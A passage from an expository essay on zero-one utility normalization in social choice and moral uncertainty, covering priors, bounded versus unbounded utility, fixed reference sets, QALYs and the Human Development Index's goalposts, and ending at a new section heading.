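Both broad versions protect Ben from peanuts. With the expected range, however, he has almost no say over ordinary snacks, because his allergy makes his decisions matter more to him on average. One could defend this as giving Ann and Ben equal influence over all their decisions, with Ben needing to use most of his to stay alive. But he didn't choose to have an allergy, and Ann gets her way on biscuits because of it. The version based on extremes avoids this because the outcomes Ann can conceive of also include dying.

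Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord take the probabilities in the formula from the decision-maker's fundamental prior. These are the probabilities the person starts from before taking any evidence into account, so they never change. They decide against using the person's current beliefs because those change as people learn and as their own choices make some later decisions more likely than others, and the weights would change with them.

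They acknowledge that it may seem no worse for the correct weights to vary over time, since the weights already vary between decision-makers with different priors. They reply that someone who used current beliefs would sometimes have to choose an option while knowing that they would wish they had chosen another.

In the kitchen example, suppose Ann and Ben are about to ban peanuts permanently and must sign a snack contract at the same time. Ann's favourite supplier is worth 0.5 more to her than Ben's, and Ben's is worth 1 more to him than Ann's. Under the current weights, Ann's preference counts for 0.5 and Ben's for 1/10.99, or 0.09, so they sign with Ann's supplier. Once the ban is in force, Ben no longer expects to face decisions about peanuts, so his expected range falls to 1 and his preference counts for 1. Ann and Ben could have predicted before signing that the new weights would favour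 his supplier.

A group also has to agree on whose prior to use. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that this problem isn't specific to normalization. If people disagree about probabilities, a group's preferences can't in general be both coherent and in line with everything its members agree on, so anyone who adds up utilities already has to assume a single set of probabilities.

### Sophie and the murderer at the door

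When a scale runs between remote extremes, everyday differences take up very little of it. This is harmless if it shrinks everyone's differences in the same proportion, but it can be disastrous if it doesn't. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord describe Sophie, who has 1% credence in a moral theory that absolutely forbids lying. Her other 99% is in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

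If Sophie normalizes over the menu, lying gets 0.99 and telling the truth gets 0.01. The result changes if she normalizes over all conceivable options. According to the absolutist theory, a lie is as bad as anything can be, so it lowers the value from 1 to 0, which at 1% credence amounts to a loss of 0.01. If we assume that a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, the utilitarian scale spans twenty billion lives. The four members of her family make up 0.0000000002 of that scale, and weighting this by her 99% credence in utilitarianism hardly changes it. The case against lying is therefore about fifty million times as strong as the case for it, and Sophie should tell the murderer the truth. According to Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, she should do so even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

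Theories that sort nearly all options into two classes cause the problem. The absolutist theory puts almost every choice Sophie makes at one end of its scale or the other, while the utilitarian theory puts almost all of them within a tiny segment of its scale. The range does not reflect this difference because it depends only on the endpoints. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord conclude that one should give up the range as a measure, but a defender of zero-one normalization has to explain the case in some other way.

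One possible reply is that people are rarely like Sophie's theories. Almost everyone has a great deal to lose by dying and to gain from a good life, so their ranges might be made up in much the same way. There could be exceptions, such as a colleague who wants the firm's logo to be blue and cares about nothing else. In a vote on the logo he would have a full point at stake, enough to outweigh hundreds of colleagues who mildly prefer green. But he would also accept any risk to his life for a slightly better chance of a blue logo, and he has nothing at stake in any other decision. It doesn't seem absurd to let him have the blue logo. The absolutist theory is different, because Sophie has an opportunity to lie on most days, so she would live much of her life by a theory she considers almost certainly false.

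Using the expected range gives a better reply, though it depends on the prior. Suppose Sophie could tell a lie in every decision she might face, and that on average five lives are at stake according to utilitarianism. A lie still loses 1 on the absolutist scale, but saving four lives is now worth 4/5. Weighted by her credences, these values come to 0.79 for lying and 0.01 against, so she lies and saves her family.

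Adding a one-in-a-million chance of facing a decision with all twenty billion lives at stake raises the expected number of lives at stake by 20,000, so saving four lives is worth only about 0.0002. The ban on lying again outweighs saving them, by about fifty to one. So replacing the extremes with an average helps Sophie only if she assigns enormous decisions an extremely low prior probability.

### Knowing what is possible

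Ana would have to know what the worst and best conceivable lives are like, and how much she would dislike or enjoy them, to place a trip to the beach on a scale between them. But she and Ben may not need to know that much to choose between the beach and the museum. Ana gains 8 units if they go to the beach instead, and Ben loses 20, so the beach ranks higher whenever Ben's range is more than 2.5 times Ana's. They can be badly wrong about both ranges and still decide correctly, as long as they are right about whether the ratio is above 2.5. Pearce also accepts incomplete information, remarking that social choice, "like most choice in life, is usually about guessing". Guessing works less well when the extremes are so remote that different people would put the ratio anywhere from 1 to 100. Peitler and Schlag themselves recommend normalizing over the menu if there is no information about what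 people want outside it.

Another difficulty is that an option's value can depend on which other options are available. Taking an apple is fine for a dinner guest if there are two and rude if there is only one, so "taking an apple" has no single place on a list of all conceivable options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give this as a reason to reject Sepielli's version, since many moral theories value options in this way. Listing "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as separate options works, but the list then has to include every option paired with every option set in which it could appear. The expected range needs no such list, because it measures the range within each option set before averaging.

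It is also unclear which outcomes count as possible. Suppose Ana would love to live for a thousand years and Ben would be bored after ninety. If such a life counts as possible, Ana's range grows and she has less say about Saturday, even though nobody has invented the medical treatment it would require. Peitler and Schlag call an alternative possible if it could be on the menu in a different situation, but they don't say how different the situation may be. They think the problem is manageable where the setting has natural bounds, as when a price can't fall below cost, and recommend using the menu where it has none. If utility is unbounded, there may be no best or worst outcome.

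With the expected range, nobody has to decide which outcomes count as possible. The thousand-year life can stay in the calculation with a very low probability and add little to Ana's range. But we consider such a life improbable because of what we have learned about human bodies, and a fundamental prior excludes everything we have learned. Someone with no evidence would have no obvious reason to think a life of a thousand years much less likely than one of eighty. If Ana and Ben use what they know to keep remote possibilities from swamping their Saturday plans, their weights will change whenever they learn something new.

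## Lotteries, infinite sets and the need for bounded utility

Most of the options so far have been certain outcomes, such as an outing or an office. Many real choices only make an outcome more or less likely, and relative utilitarianism ranks lotteries too. One might therefore expect the weights to change when the normalizing set also contains every lottery over the outcomes.

If there are finitely many outcomes, adding lotteries to the option set doesn't change a person's highest and lowest utilities, because a lottery's utility is a weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. For example, a coin toss between the beach and the cinema is worth 7 to Ana, which is within her range of 2 to 10.

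### Outcomes that people can reach only by chance

This argument assumes that the set also contains each outcome as a sure thing, but a list of the things people can do often leaves some of these sure things out. Suppose everyone who visits the beach on Saturday gets a free ticket in a raffle for a house by the sea. Winning would add 1,000,000 to Ana's utility and nothing to Ben's, and the chance of winning is 1 in 100,000. The ticket therefore raises Ana's utility for the beach by only 10, from 10 to 20.

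| Normalizing set | Ana's range | Ben's range | Beach total minus museum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three outings | 18 | 40 | 18/18 − 20/40 = 0.5 |
| Everything that could result from them | 1,000,008 | 40 | 18/1,000,008 − 20/40 ≈ −0.5 |

Ana and Ben go to the beach if they normalize over acts and to the museum if they normalize over outcomes. They would also go to the museum if they added all lotteries over the outcomes, because one of those lotteries gives Ana the house for certain.

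If people have claims only on what they could get, the range should come from acts, since nobody can hand Ana the house. But her weight then depends on the odds. If only 100 people enter the raffle, the ticket is worth 10,000 to her and her range grows to 10,008. The weight of her preference for the cinema over the museum falls from 0.11 to 0.0002, so she has less say about the cinema because her chances in a raffle at the beach have improved. Ana and Ben also have to agree on the odds.

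Normalizing over outcomes avoids both problems, but only because it treats a one-in-a-trillion chance of the house the same as a certainty. The two methods differ most for an agent, human or artificial, whose actions have tiny chances of enormous effects.

### Sets without a best option

An infinite set may have no best option even if utility is bounded. Suppose Ana can stay at the beach for any length of time under eight hours, and each hour is worth 1 to her. For every stay there is a slightly longer one, so none is best. Normalization can still use the supremum, the smallest number that none of her utilities exceeds, which is 8 here. The infimum is the largest number that none of them falls below, and the range is the supremum minus the infimum. If a best option exists, the supremum is its utility, so nothing changes in the cases discussed so far. Ana has no best option, so no stay gets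 a normalized score of exactly 1.

In an appendix to an early version of their paper, Peitler and Schlag extend their theorems to infinite sets in this way. Their proof for finite sets compares the menu with polar options, each of which is best for one person and worst for everyone else. These options have to be comparable to the menu, but a polar option for Ana would be worth 8, and no lottery over stays of less than eight hours is worth that much. They therefore use a weaker notion. An option *a* is approximately comparable if, for each person and every ε between 0 and 1, there are lotteries *x* and *y* over the other options such that the person is indifferent between *y* and a gamble that gives *a* with probability 1 − ε and *x* otherwise.

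A full eight hours passes this test, because a 99% chance of it and a 1% chance of going straight home is worth 7.92 to Ana, the same as a stay of 7.92 hours. An option worth 9 fails, because a 99% chance of it is worth 8.91, which is still more than 8. In general, an option passes if everyone's utility for it lies between their infimum and supremum, inclusive. The theorem for menu-based normalization also holds here, with infima and suprema as the endpoints, if we require that removing approximately comparable options from the menu doesn't change the ranking of the rest.

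The theorem for normalizing over every possible alternative needs no new axiom, but both theorems now cover only cases in which each person has a best and a worst possible alternative. This excludes some people with bounded utility. If a life of *N* years is worth *N*/(*N* + 50) to somebody, their utility approaches 1 without ever reaching it, so no life is best, although the formula would still work. If a group includes even one such person, the theorems don't cover it. The axioms then don't apply to the group at all, so they don't imply that the planner should leave that person out.

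This gap is easy to fill for menu-based normalization. Even if Ana would like to live forever, her utilities for the three outings are finite. If we extend Arrow's independence to people like her, we can replace her utilities for unavailable options with bounded ones and then apply the theorem. We can't do this when the normalizing set contains every possible alternative, because her utilities for unavailable lives then determine her range.

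### What happens when utility has no limit

Suppose each further year of life is worth 1 to Ana, and there is no limit to how long a life could be. The range of her utility is then infinite, so the formula divides every difference in her utility by infinity. If we take the result to be 0, the planner treats her as indifferent among all options. This violates strong Pareto, since the planner would see no improvement in giving her ten more years without making anyone else worse off. If her utility had no lower limit either, her normalized utilities would be undefined, because the formula would divide infinity by infinity.

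A natural response is to include only lives of up to *N* years and let *N* grow. Suppose each year is also worth 1 to Ben, but only up to age ninety. His range is then 90 whenever *N* is at least 90, while Ana's is *N*. A clinic can give either ten more years to Ana or one more year to Ben, who would otherwise die at seventy.

| Longest life in the set | Ten years for Ana | One year for Ben |
|---|---|---|
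| 90 years | 0.1111 | 0.0111 |
| 900 years | 0.0111 | 0.0111 |
| 9,000 years | 0.0011 | 0.0111 |
| 90,000 years | 0.0001 | 0.0111 |

Above 900 years, the clinic should treat Ben. Offering Ana a thousand years instead of ten would only raise this threshold to 90,000 years. For any finite gain to Ana, Ben's year outweighs it in a large enough set.

The planner could adopt whichever ranking holds for all sufficiently large *N*, which means following Ben's preferences first and Ana's only when Ben is indifferent. This rule satisfies strong Pareto, but it ranks a one-in-a-billion chance of an extra day for Ben above a million years for Ana. It also violates the von Neumann-Morgenstern continuity condition, which requires some chance of Ben's extra day to be exactly as good as Ana's million years. The person with unlimited wants has almost no influence under this rule, whereas a utility monster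 would dominate a sum of raw utilities.

The same happens to moral theories. Sophie's utilitarianism was capped at ten billion happy lives, and without a cap it would have no weight against the ban on lying.

Now suppose Ben values every further year as well, and the clinic can give Ana ten years or Ben fifteen. Each outcome specifies how long Ana and Ben each live. There are many ways to enlarge the set step by step until it includes every such pair.

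| Lives included at step *N* | Ana's weight : Ben's weight | Treatment goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Up to *N* years for each | 1 : 1 | Ben |
| Up to *N* for Ana, 2*N* for Ben | 2 : 1 | Ana |
| Up to *N* for Ana, *N*² for Ben | *N* : 1 | Ana, from *N* = 2 |
| Up to *N*² for Ana, *N* for Ben | 1 : *N* | Ben |

All four sequences eventually cover the same outcomes, but they lead to different weights. If the planner extends Ana's longest life tenfold, then Ben's, then Ana's again, and so on, the ratio of their weights never settles. It does settle if both care about the same quantity. If each year that humanity survives is worth 1 to Ana and 3 to Ben, a cutoff of *N* years gives them ranges of *N* and 3*N*, so her weight is always three times his. But people who want unlimited amounts of different things, such as years of life and works of art, have no such common cutoff.

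### The argument from infinite lotteries

Zero-one normalization would be safe if rational people never had unbounded utilities. There is a well-known argument that they can't have them, at least if they have preferences over all countable lotteries, meaning lotteries whose outcomes can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Suppose a person's utility has no upper limit. There is then an outcome worth at least 2 to them, another worth at least 4, and in general an outcome *x*<sub>n</sub> worth at least 2<sup>n</sup>. Take the lottery that gives *x*<sub>n</sub> with probability 2<sup>−n</sup>. These probabilities add up to 1, and each outcome contributes at least 1 to the expected utility:

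$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 2^{-n}\, u(x_n) \ge 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots = \infty$$

This is the St Petersburg game, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) reaches the conclusion without summing infinitely many terms. A version of the lottery that pays nothing if the result would have been later than *x*<sub>n</sub> is worth at least *n*. The full lottery is better, because it never pays less and sometimes pays more, so its utility would have to exceed every whole number. No real number does. An analogous lottery over ever worse outcomes shows that utility needs a lower limit too.

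The argument assumes that people have preferences over every lottery of this kind, that each lottery has a real number as its utility, and that one lottery is better than another if it pays at least as much in every case and more in some, even when there are infinitely many cases. Von Neumann and Morgenstern don't make the first assumption. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, describes their approach as allowing outcomes of any finite utility while ruling out single gambles with unlimited payoffs.

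Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts, which assign an outcome to every possible state of the world. According to *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), preferences satisfy Savage's axioms if and only if they maximize expected utility for some bounded utility function and a unique probability measure of a certain kind. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn published a proof in 1970 that the axioms entail the bound. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) traces the bound to two features of the theory: the states can be divided into infinitely many events that each have positive probability, and every assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act. The acts therefore always include the St Petersburg game.

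Savage's theorem yields bounded utility even though he required probabilities to add up only for finitely many mutually exclusive events. *On rereading Savage* (2021) quotes him as saying he knew of no argument for extending this requirement to infinitely many.

Other theories allow unbounded utility. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* evaluates the unbounded part of an act separately, as a "bubble" in the person's preferences, and the forum post *Utility need not be bounded* claims that a revision of Savage's axioms consistently allows unbounded utilities. But these theories can't make zero-one normalization work, because they let Ana coherently value every further year equally, which leaves her utility range infinite.

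### Are unbounded preferences irrational?

Russell and Isaacs argue that people with such preferences make choices they can foresee will leave them worse off. Suppose Lin values every dollar equally and has a ticket for a St Petersburg game that pays 2<sup>n</sup> dollars if the first heads comes on the *n*th toss. Somebody offers to swap it for $100 plus a ticket for the same game played with another coin. Lin has to spend $50 on travel to make the swap, which is less than the $100 she would receive, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She could have foreseen this, because she would have refused the swap whatever the other ticket had won.

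Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose a question has several possible answers, perhaps infinitely many. If one option is at least as good as another given each answer, and better given at least one answer with nonzero probability, the principle requires that it be better overall. Savage accepted the principle for finitely many answers. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for his version, such as that one shouldn't pay to avoid information, support the infinite version equally well.

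But the principle doesn't quite require bounded utility. It rules out endless sequences of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, measured from a common baseline, but it allows some things to be infinitely better than others. Maggie, in their example, prefers any chance of going to the aquarium, however small, to a certain trip to the park, which she prefers to staying home. She has a best and a worst outcome, yet the park can't be scored on a zero-one scale. Its score would have to be the probability of the aquarium (with home as the alternative) that she finds exactly as good as the park, but zero is too low and any positive number is too high. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* argues that the economist Robert Aumann's case for bounded utilities fails if the best outcome is infinitely better than the others. Zero-one normalization would then ignore every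 preference among the others.

There are also strong arguments for unbounded utility. Russell and Isaacs quote the philosopher Vann McGee, who points out that if utility is bounded, there must be some future date such that we should give up a thousand years of bliss starting then for a Snickers bar today. Goodsell develops a related argument about the value of other people's lives. Suppose this value is bounded, and that *n* happy lives come very close to the limit. Consider two gambles on a fair coin.

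| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | One happy person, with an extra chocolate bar | *n* out of 100*n* people survive infancy and live happily |
| No chocolate | One happy person, without the bar | All 100*n* people survive infancy and live happily |

The value of saving *n* lives is already close to the limit, so saving the other 99*n* adds less than the chocolate bar does, and the first gamble is better. Goodsell finds this ridiculous, so he gives up the Countable Sure Thing Principle, keeps Savage's finite version, and proves the resulting theory is consistent with unbounded utility.

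Russell and Isaacs admit that they don't know what to think, but a rule for combining everybody's preferences has to handle unbounded preferences even if they are irrational, because some people might have them. Total utilitarianism, for instance, is unbounded if there is no limit to how many happy people there could be.

### Leaving people out, capping utilities or restricting the set

One could accept that some preferences cannot be put on a zero-one scale. Excluding them might be acceptable for moral theories if one thinks, like Sepielli, that nobody can be unfair to a theory. Excluding Ana is much harder to defend. She would lose any say about Saturday because she wants a very long life, and she could get it back by claiming that she would be bored after a million years.

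The planner could instead cap her utilities. If lives beyond ninety years count the same as ninety, the planner will be indifferent between giving her 100 years and 200, though she isn't. A curve such as *N*/(*N* + 50) still gives longer lives higher utility, but it misrepresents her attitude to risk. She would prefer a coin toss between 0 and 110 years to a certain 50, because the toss gives her 55 on average. On the curve, the toss scores 0.34 and the certain 50 years score 0.5, so the planner would overrule her even if nobody else were affected. Whoever picks the constant also decides how much weight she gets, since her first year scores 0.02 with a constant of 50 and 0.002 with a constant of 500.

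Someone who believes that Ana's real preferences must be bounded doesn't have to overrule her, but still needs to know where the limit is. We can learn little about it from her choices among ordinary lives, and intuitions about enormous numbers are unreliable. Russell and Isaacs cite an experiment in which one group was willing to pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another group was to save 2,000.

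Restricting the option set leaves Ana's preferences unchanged. One way to do this is to include only available acts, whose utilities can have a finite range even if those of outcomes don't. If the chance of winning a prize worth *V* is never more than 10/*V*, no raffle ticket adds more than 10 to expected utility. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the St Petersburg game because nobody has an unlimited bank to pay the prizes from. Goodsell replies that payment needn't be guaranteed, since the chance of payment may fall as the prize grows and the expected utility will still be infinite if that chance falls slowly enough. Also, normalization requires more than each gamble having a finite value. If there is always a better gamble available, Ana's range over acts is infinite too.

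*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* considers the expected range a better way to cover all decisions than the range over all conceivable options, but the expected range can also be infinite. Suppose Ana might face menus on which her utility range is 2, 4, 8 and so on. If their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, her expected range is infinite. If they are 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, it is 3. Normalizing by an infinite range would leave her with no weight, so whether she has any depends on how quickly the prior probabilities of menus fall as their stakes rise.

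Limiting the outcomes themselves is more reliable. If the set contains lives of up to 120 years, Ana has a range of 120 and Ben one of 90, and the planner respects both people's preferences, including those about risk. Raising the limit to 300 years would reduce Ana's weight by 60%, so the limit needs some justification other than the result it produces. The limit doesn't have to cover everything that could happen, though. If Ana could live to 130, the formula would give that life a score of 1.08, and her weight would stay the same.

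## The case for a fixed reference set

A 120-year limit on the lives that count towards Ana's range is an example of a fixed reference set. A group that uses one agrees on a list of outcomes in advance and takes everybody's endpoints from that list, whatever the menu. Each person's range and weight therefore stay the same from one decision to the next. The method has the same advantages as a scale that covers every possible outcome, such as menu independence and freedom from cycles, but people only have to compare a few outcomes they can picture. It still violates Arrow's independence, as Ben's change of mind about Lisbon showed.

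The shortest possible list has one low outcome *L* and one high outcome *H*, the same for everybody:

$$n_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - u_i(L)}{u_i(H) - u_i(L)}$$

This makes sense only if everyone prefers *H* to *L*. Suppose the firm picks a silent office as the low outcome and a lively one as the high outcome, but Cal prefers silence. His denominator is then negative, so the formula gives lower scores to the outcomes he likes more. This can't happen if the group instead uses each person's own worst and best outcomes from the list.

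### Scores below 0 and above 1

Options outside the reference set can score below 0 or above 1. On the January list, cleaning the flat is worth −30 to Ana and Lisbon is worth 50. A trip to Japan worth 66 to her would score 96/80 = 1.2, and a day in hospital worth −50 would score −20/80 = −0.25. Both scores still correspond to gambles. Ana finds Lisbon as good as a gamble with a five-in-six chance of Japan and a one-in-six chance of cleaning. She finds cleaning as good as a gamble with a 20% chance of Lisbon and an 80% chance of hospital.

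Allowing scores outside the scale protects Ben in the vote on peanuts. Suppose the firm's reference set is a list of ordinary snacks, from stale crackers to cake, and each person's scores for the list range from 0 to 1. Allowing peanuts adds at most 1 each for Ann and Cal, while a fatal reaction lowers Ben's score by 1,000. The proposal fails even though nobody's death is on the list. Ben also keeps an equal say over biscuits, which he would lose if the weights came from expected ranges.

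But a narrow list can also give somebody far too much weight. If Cal hardly notices what he eats, his range over the snacks might be 0.01, and a preference about the office music worth 1 to him would count for 100 points. If he doesn't care about snacks at all, his range is 0, and the usual convention is to give him 0 for everything. The planner would then ignore his views on music even if nobody else cared about the music, which violates strong Pareto. So the list has to include something each person cares about, and it is safest to use it for decisions about similar options.

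### Sprumont's relevant outcomes

Sprumont's 2019 proposal builds a reference set into the formal theory. The group chooses among acts whose outcomes depend on unknown facts, and its members may disagree about the probabilities. Suppose the firm can lease an office beside a planned railway station. Everyone will have a ten-minute commute if the railway opens and a two-hour commute if it doesn't. If these are everyone's best and worst relevant outcomes, the short commute scores 1 and the long one scores 0. Ann thinks the railway has a 50% chance of opening and Ben thinks 20%, so the lease scores 0.5 for her and 0.2 for him. The firm may have no lease available that guarantees either commute. Peitler and Schlag note that one can't simply reinterpret Sprumont's reference set as the menu, because it contains outcomes, not acts.

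Under Sprumont's axioms, adding options to the list is harmless if it changes nobody's best or worst outcome, but he takes the list itself as given.

In *On relative egalitarianism*, Sprumont (2012) calls the definition of the set of alternatives a fundamental ethical issue that one can't address without knowing more about the alternatives. He lets the planner use only people's preferences over the chosen set, partly because it may be difficult to find out what people think of arbitrary alternatives outside it. He adds that a large, unstructured collection of alternatives offers no natural reference point outside the set. Both reasons are weaker for subjects with familiar extremes, such as health.

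### Feasible and just alternatives

One way to narrow the list is to leave out outcomes that would be wrong to bring about. According to Sprumont, the set in Dhillon and Mertens's theorem should contain the alternatives that are "both feasible and just". He uses "just" to mean only ethically acceptable, and suggests "lawful" as a fair approximation. Gonczarowski and Segev quote Dhillon and Mertens as wanting the set to include each person's best and worst alternatives within the "universal" set. The two descriptions are compatible if the universal set already excludes unjust alternatives. Dhillon and Mertens would then be asking for a broad, stable set rather than the options available today.

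Their theorem doesn't itself require the set to be stable. Sprumont notes that they keep it fixed and use no axiom to connect the rankings for different sets.

Excluding unjust alternatives from the normalizing set protects people from losing weight merely because somebody could wrong them. Suppose the firm could dismiss Cal because of his religion. The dismissal would be worth −30 to him, and its value to Ann and Ben would lie within their existing ranges. If the set includes the dismissal, Cal's range grows from 10 to 40, and he loses his preferred office, as he did when a remote site was on the list. If the firm excludes the dismissal as unjust, he keeps his full weight.

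Now suppose Ben would love to see Cal dismissed and values that outcome at 40. Including it would stretch Ben's range to 40 as well, so his views about offices get four times as much weight if it is excluded. That gives him only the same say about offices as his colleagues, even if it may look like a reward for bigotry.

Deciding what counts as just is harder. Reading "just" as "lawful" works for a firm, but not for a parliament that uses the rule to decide what should be lawful. Suppose a country bans Sunday shopping, has equally many supporters and opponents of it, and everyone's utilities span a range of 10 over the currently lawful outcomes. Supporters already have their best lawful outcome, and each would gain 10 more if the ban were lifted. Each opponent would lose 6, but would be no worse off than in their worst lawful outcome. After normalization, each supporter gains 10/10 = 1 and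 each opponent loses 6/10 = 0.6, so parliament lifts the ban. Sunday shopping then joins the set of lawful outcomes, which widens the supporters' range to 20. Their normalized gain shrinks to 0.5, less than the opponents' loss of 0.6, so parliament should restore the ban. But that narrows the supporters' range to 10 again, so parliament should lift the ban again. Avoiding this cycle requires a standard of justice that doesn't depend on the decision at hand.

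### Death and full health

Health economists have used a fixed pair of endpoints for decades. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a number for the person's state of health. Being dead counts as 0 and full health as 1 for everyone. One way to find the numbers in between is the standard gamble, in which people state the highest risk of immediate death they would accept for a treatment that otherwise restores full health. Someone who would accept a risk of up to 10% to end chronic pain gives life with that pain a value of 0.9.

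Some health states score below 0, meaning that they are rated worse than being dead. In the British values for the three-level version of EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire, the worst state scores −0.594. QALYs thus use death as a reference point without treating it as the worst possible outcome.

Maximizing QALYs isn't quite relative utilitarianism, because the scale applies to each year, not to a whole life. Saving somebody with forty healthy years ahead adds 40 to the total, and saving somebody with five adds 5. The endpoints make a healthy year count the same whoever lives it. A public health service can defend this as fair without claiming that everybody enjoys healthy years equally.

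The scale has a problem when people differ in how much the endpoints matter to them. Suppose Ann and Ben both have chronic pain. Ann would accept a 10% risk of death to be rid of it, and Ben would accept 50%. Their values for a year in pain are 0.9 and 0.5, so a year without pain adds 0.1 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben. If a clinic can treat only one of them, it should choose Ben.

Ben's answer has two possible explanations. The pain may be five times as bad for him as for Ann, or it may be equally bad while the difference between full health and death matters to him only a fifth as much. He would accept the same risks in either case. Using a scale with fixed endpoints means assuming the first explanation. If the second is true, the clinic gives Ben priority because he is less attached to life.

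Health agencies usually avoid this by using average values from the general public instead of each patient's own. If the average value of a year in pain is 0.7, treating either Ann or Ben adds 0.3. But using the average can conflict with a patient's own preferences over lotteries, even in a decision that affects nobody else. Ben would choose an operation with a 40% risk of death, because a 60% chance of full health scores 0.6 and staying in pain scores only 0.5 for him. With the public's 0.7, staying in pain scores higher than the operation.

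### The goalposts of the Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index once had the same difficulty with moving endpoints as zero-one utility normalization. It uses the same arithmetic to put national figures for life expectancy, education and income on scales from 0 to 1, then combines them. These figures are indicators for countries, not people's utilities, so the index doesn't tell us how to compare Ann with Ben.

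From its launch in 1990, the index mostly took its endpoints from the lowest and highest figures among the countries it covered. A country's score could therefore fall while its own figures improved. Suppose life expectancy in a country rises from 60 to 61, while the lowest figure in the world rises from 40 to 45 and the highest from 78 to 80. The country's score drops from 20/38 = 0.53 to 16/35 = 0.46, mainly because the lowest figure rose by more than its own.

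The 1994 edition introduced fixed goalposts to make scores comparable over time. It set them at the most extreme values observed or expected over about sixty years. For life expectancy they were 25 and 85 years, so the country in the example would have risen from 0.58 to 0.6.

The Development Programme went back to observed maxima in 2010, then adopted fixed goalposts again in 2014, including a ceiling of $75,000 for income per person. Income above the ceiling adds nothing to a country's score. Such a cap can be reasonable in an index of development, but a planner who capped people's utilities in the same way would violate strong Pareto.

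The Development Programme can choose the goalposts for a development index based on what it wants to measure. If it thinks an extra year of life should count for more relative to income, it can set the goalposts accordingly. But a planner who adjusts the endpoints for Ann, Ben and Cal changes how much each person counts.

### Handpicking the set

The three office sites show how easily a planner could get the desired result by handpicking the reference set, as Peitler and Schlag warn. When the three sites were the normalizing set, *y* won. Now suppose one consultant proposes taking the endpoints from a list of commutes, from two hours on a train to a short walk, and another proposes a list of rooms, from a desk in a noisy hall to a private office. Everyone agrees on the worst and best commute and the worst and best room.

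| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour commute | −5 | −25 | −25 |
| Short walk | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Noisy hall | −25 | −5 | −5 |
| Private office | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Ann reads on trains and needs quiet to work, while Ben and Cal don't read on trains and can work without quiet. Ann's utilities have a range of 20 on the list of commutes and 40 on the list of rooms. Ben's and Cal's each have a range of 40 on commutes and 20 on rooms. Normalizing the original utilities of the three sites on each list gives the following totals.

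| Reference set | *x* | *y* | *w* | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commutes | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | *x*, *w*, *y* |
| Rooms | 1.575 | 1.925 | 1.75 | *y*, *w*, *x* |
| Both lists together | 2.225 | 2.275 | 2.25 | *y*, *w*, *x* |

Switching from commutes to rooms reverses the whole order. Neither consultant has to misreport anyone's preferences or add another office, and both lists cover things that matter in an office. The combined list seems a fair compromise because it gives all three people a range of 40, but the weights would change again if a third consultant added a list of neighbourhoods and Cal felt more strongly about those than the other two people did.

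Handpicking also does more lasting damage here than adding a spoiler to a single menu. If the firm permanently adopts the list of commutes, Ann's preferences get twice the weight of Ben's or Cal's in every later decision, including those unrelated to commuting.

### Replies to the objection

One safeguard is to settle the list before anybody knows the menu. If the firm had to adopt its list a year before looking for an office, nobody could tailor it to *x*, *y* and *w*. But Ann would already know that she minds commuting less than her colleagues do, and she could argue for the list of commutes because it gives her more weight whatever the menu turns out to be. To prevent people from favouring a particular person, the members would also have to choose the list without knowing their own tastes.

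A list made long in advance can also become outdated, as the goalposts of the Human Development Index did. New people join the firm, and new outcomes become important. If the list is never revised, its weights may no longer make sense, but each revision is a new opportunity to handpick the options on it.

Another reply is to make the procedure public. If the firm publishes its list along with everyone's ranges, Ben and Cal can see that the commutes would halve their weight relative to Ann's, and they can object. This makes quiet manipulation harder but provides no way to resolve the objection. In a majority vote, Ben and Cal would pick the list of rooms and give themselves twice Ann's weight. Relative utilitarianism can't settle the matter either, because adding up people's preferences about normalizing sets already requires a normalizing set.

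The procedure could at least require symmetry, so that nobody may list Cal's dismissal without also listing Ann's and Ben's. This would rule out lists that contain a disaster for only one person, but not the list of commutes, since everyone gets the same two-hour journey. Ann's smaller range on that list still gives her extra weight. This is unfair if she minds commuting half as much as the others do, but it matches the real strength of her preferences if she minds it as much as they do and feels twice as strongly about everything else. We can't learn which is true from her choices, just as the clinic couldn't learn how bad Ben's pain was from his attitude to risk.

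The planner has less freedom if the list may contain only outcomes that everyone regards as extreme compared with everything else in their lives, such as death. Agreement on the extremes within one subject, as with the commutes, isn't enough. Few outcomes are that extreme, so the planner has fewer to handpick from, and a minor taste such as Ann's fondness for trains has little effect on the weights.

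But people can agree that death is terrible and still differ in how terrible it is for them, so Ben's case remains. Some decisions also lack a shared reference point. Gonczarowski and Segev apply their rule to the allocation of housing, internships and school places, where no money changes hands and people have no outside option that could serve as a common zero. A housing office could still include death in its reference set, but it would then have to ask applicants what risk of dying they would accept for a larger flat.

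## Whether other ways of scaling avoid the problem

A handpicked reference set changes people's weights by moving only the endpoints of each person's scale, their worst and best options. Zero-one normalization may seem fragile because it relies on so few options, and a scale based on all of them may seem harder to distort.

### Scaling by sums, means and variance

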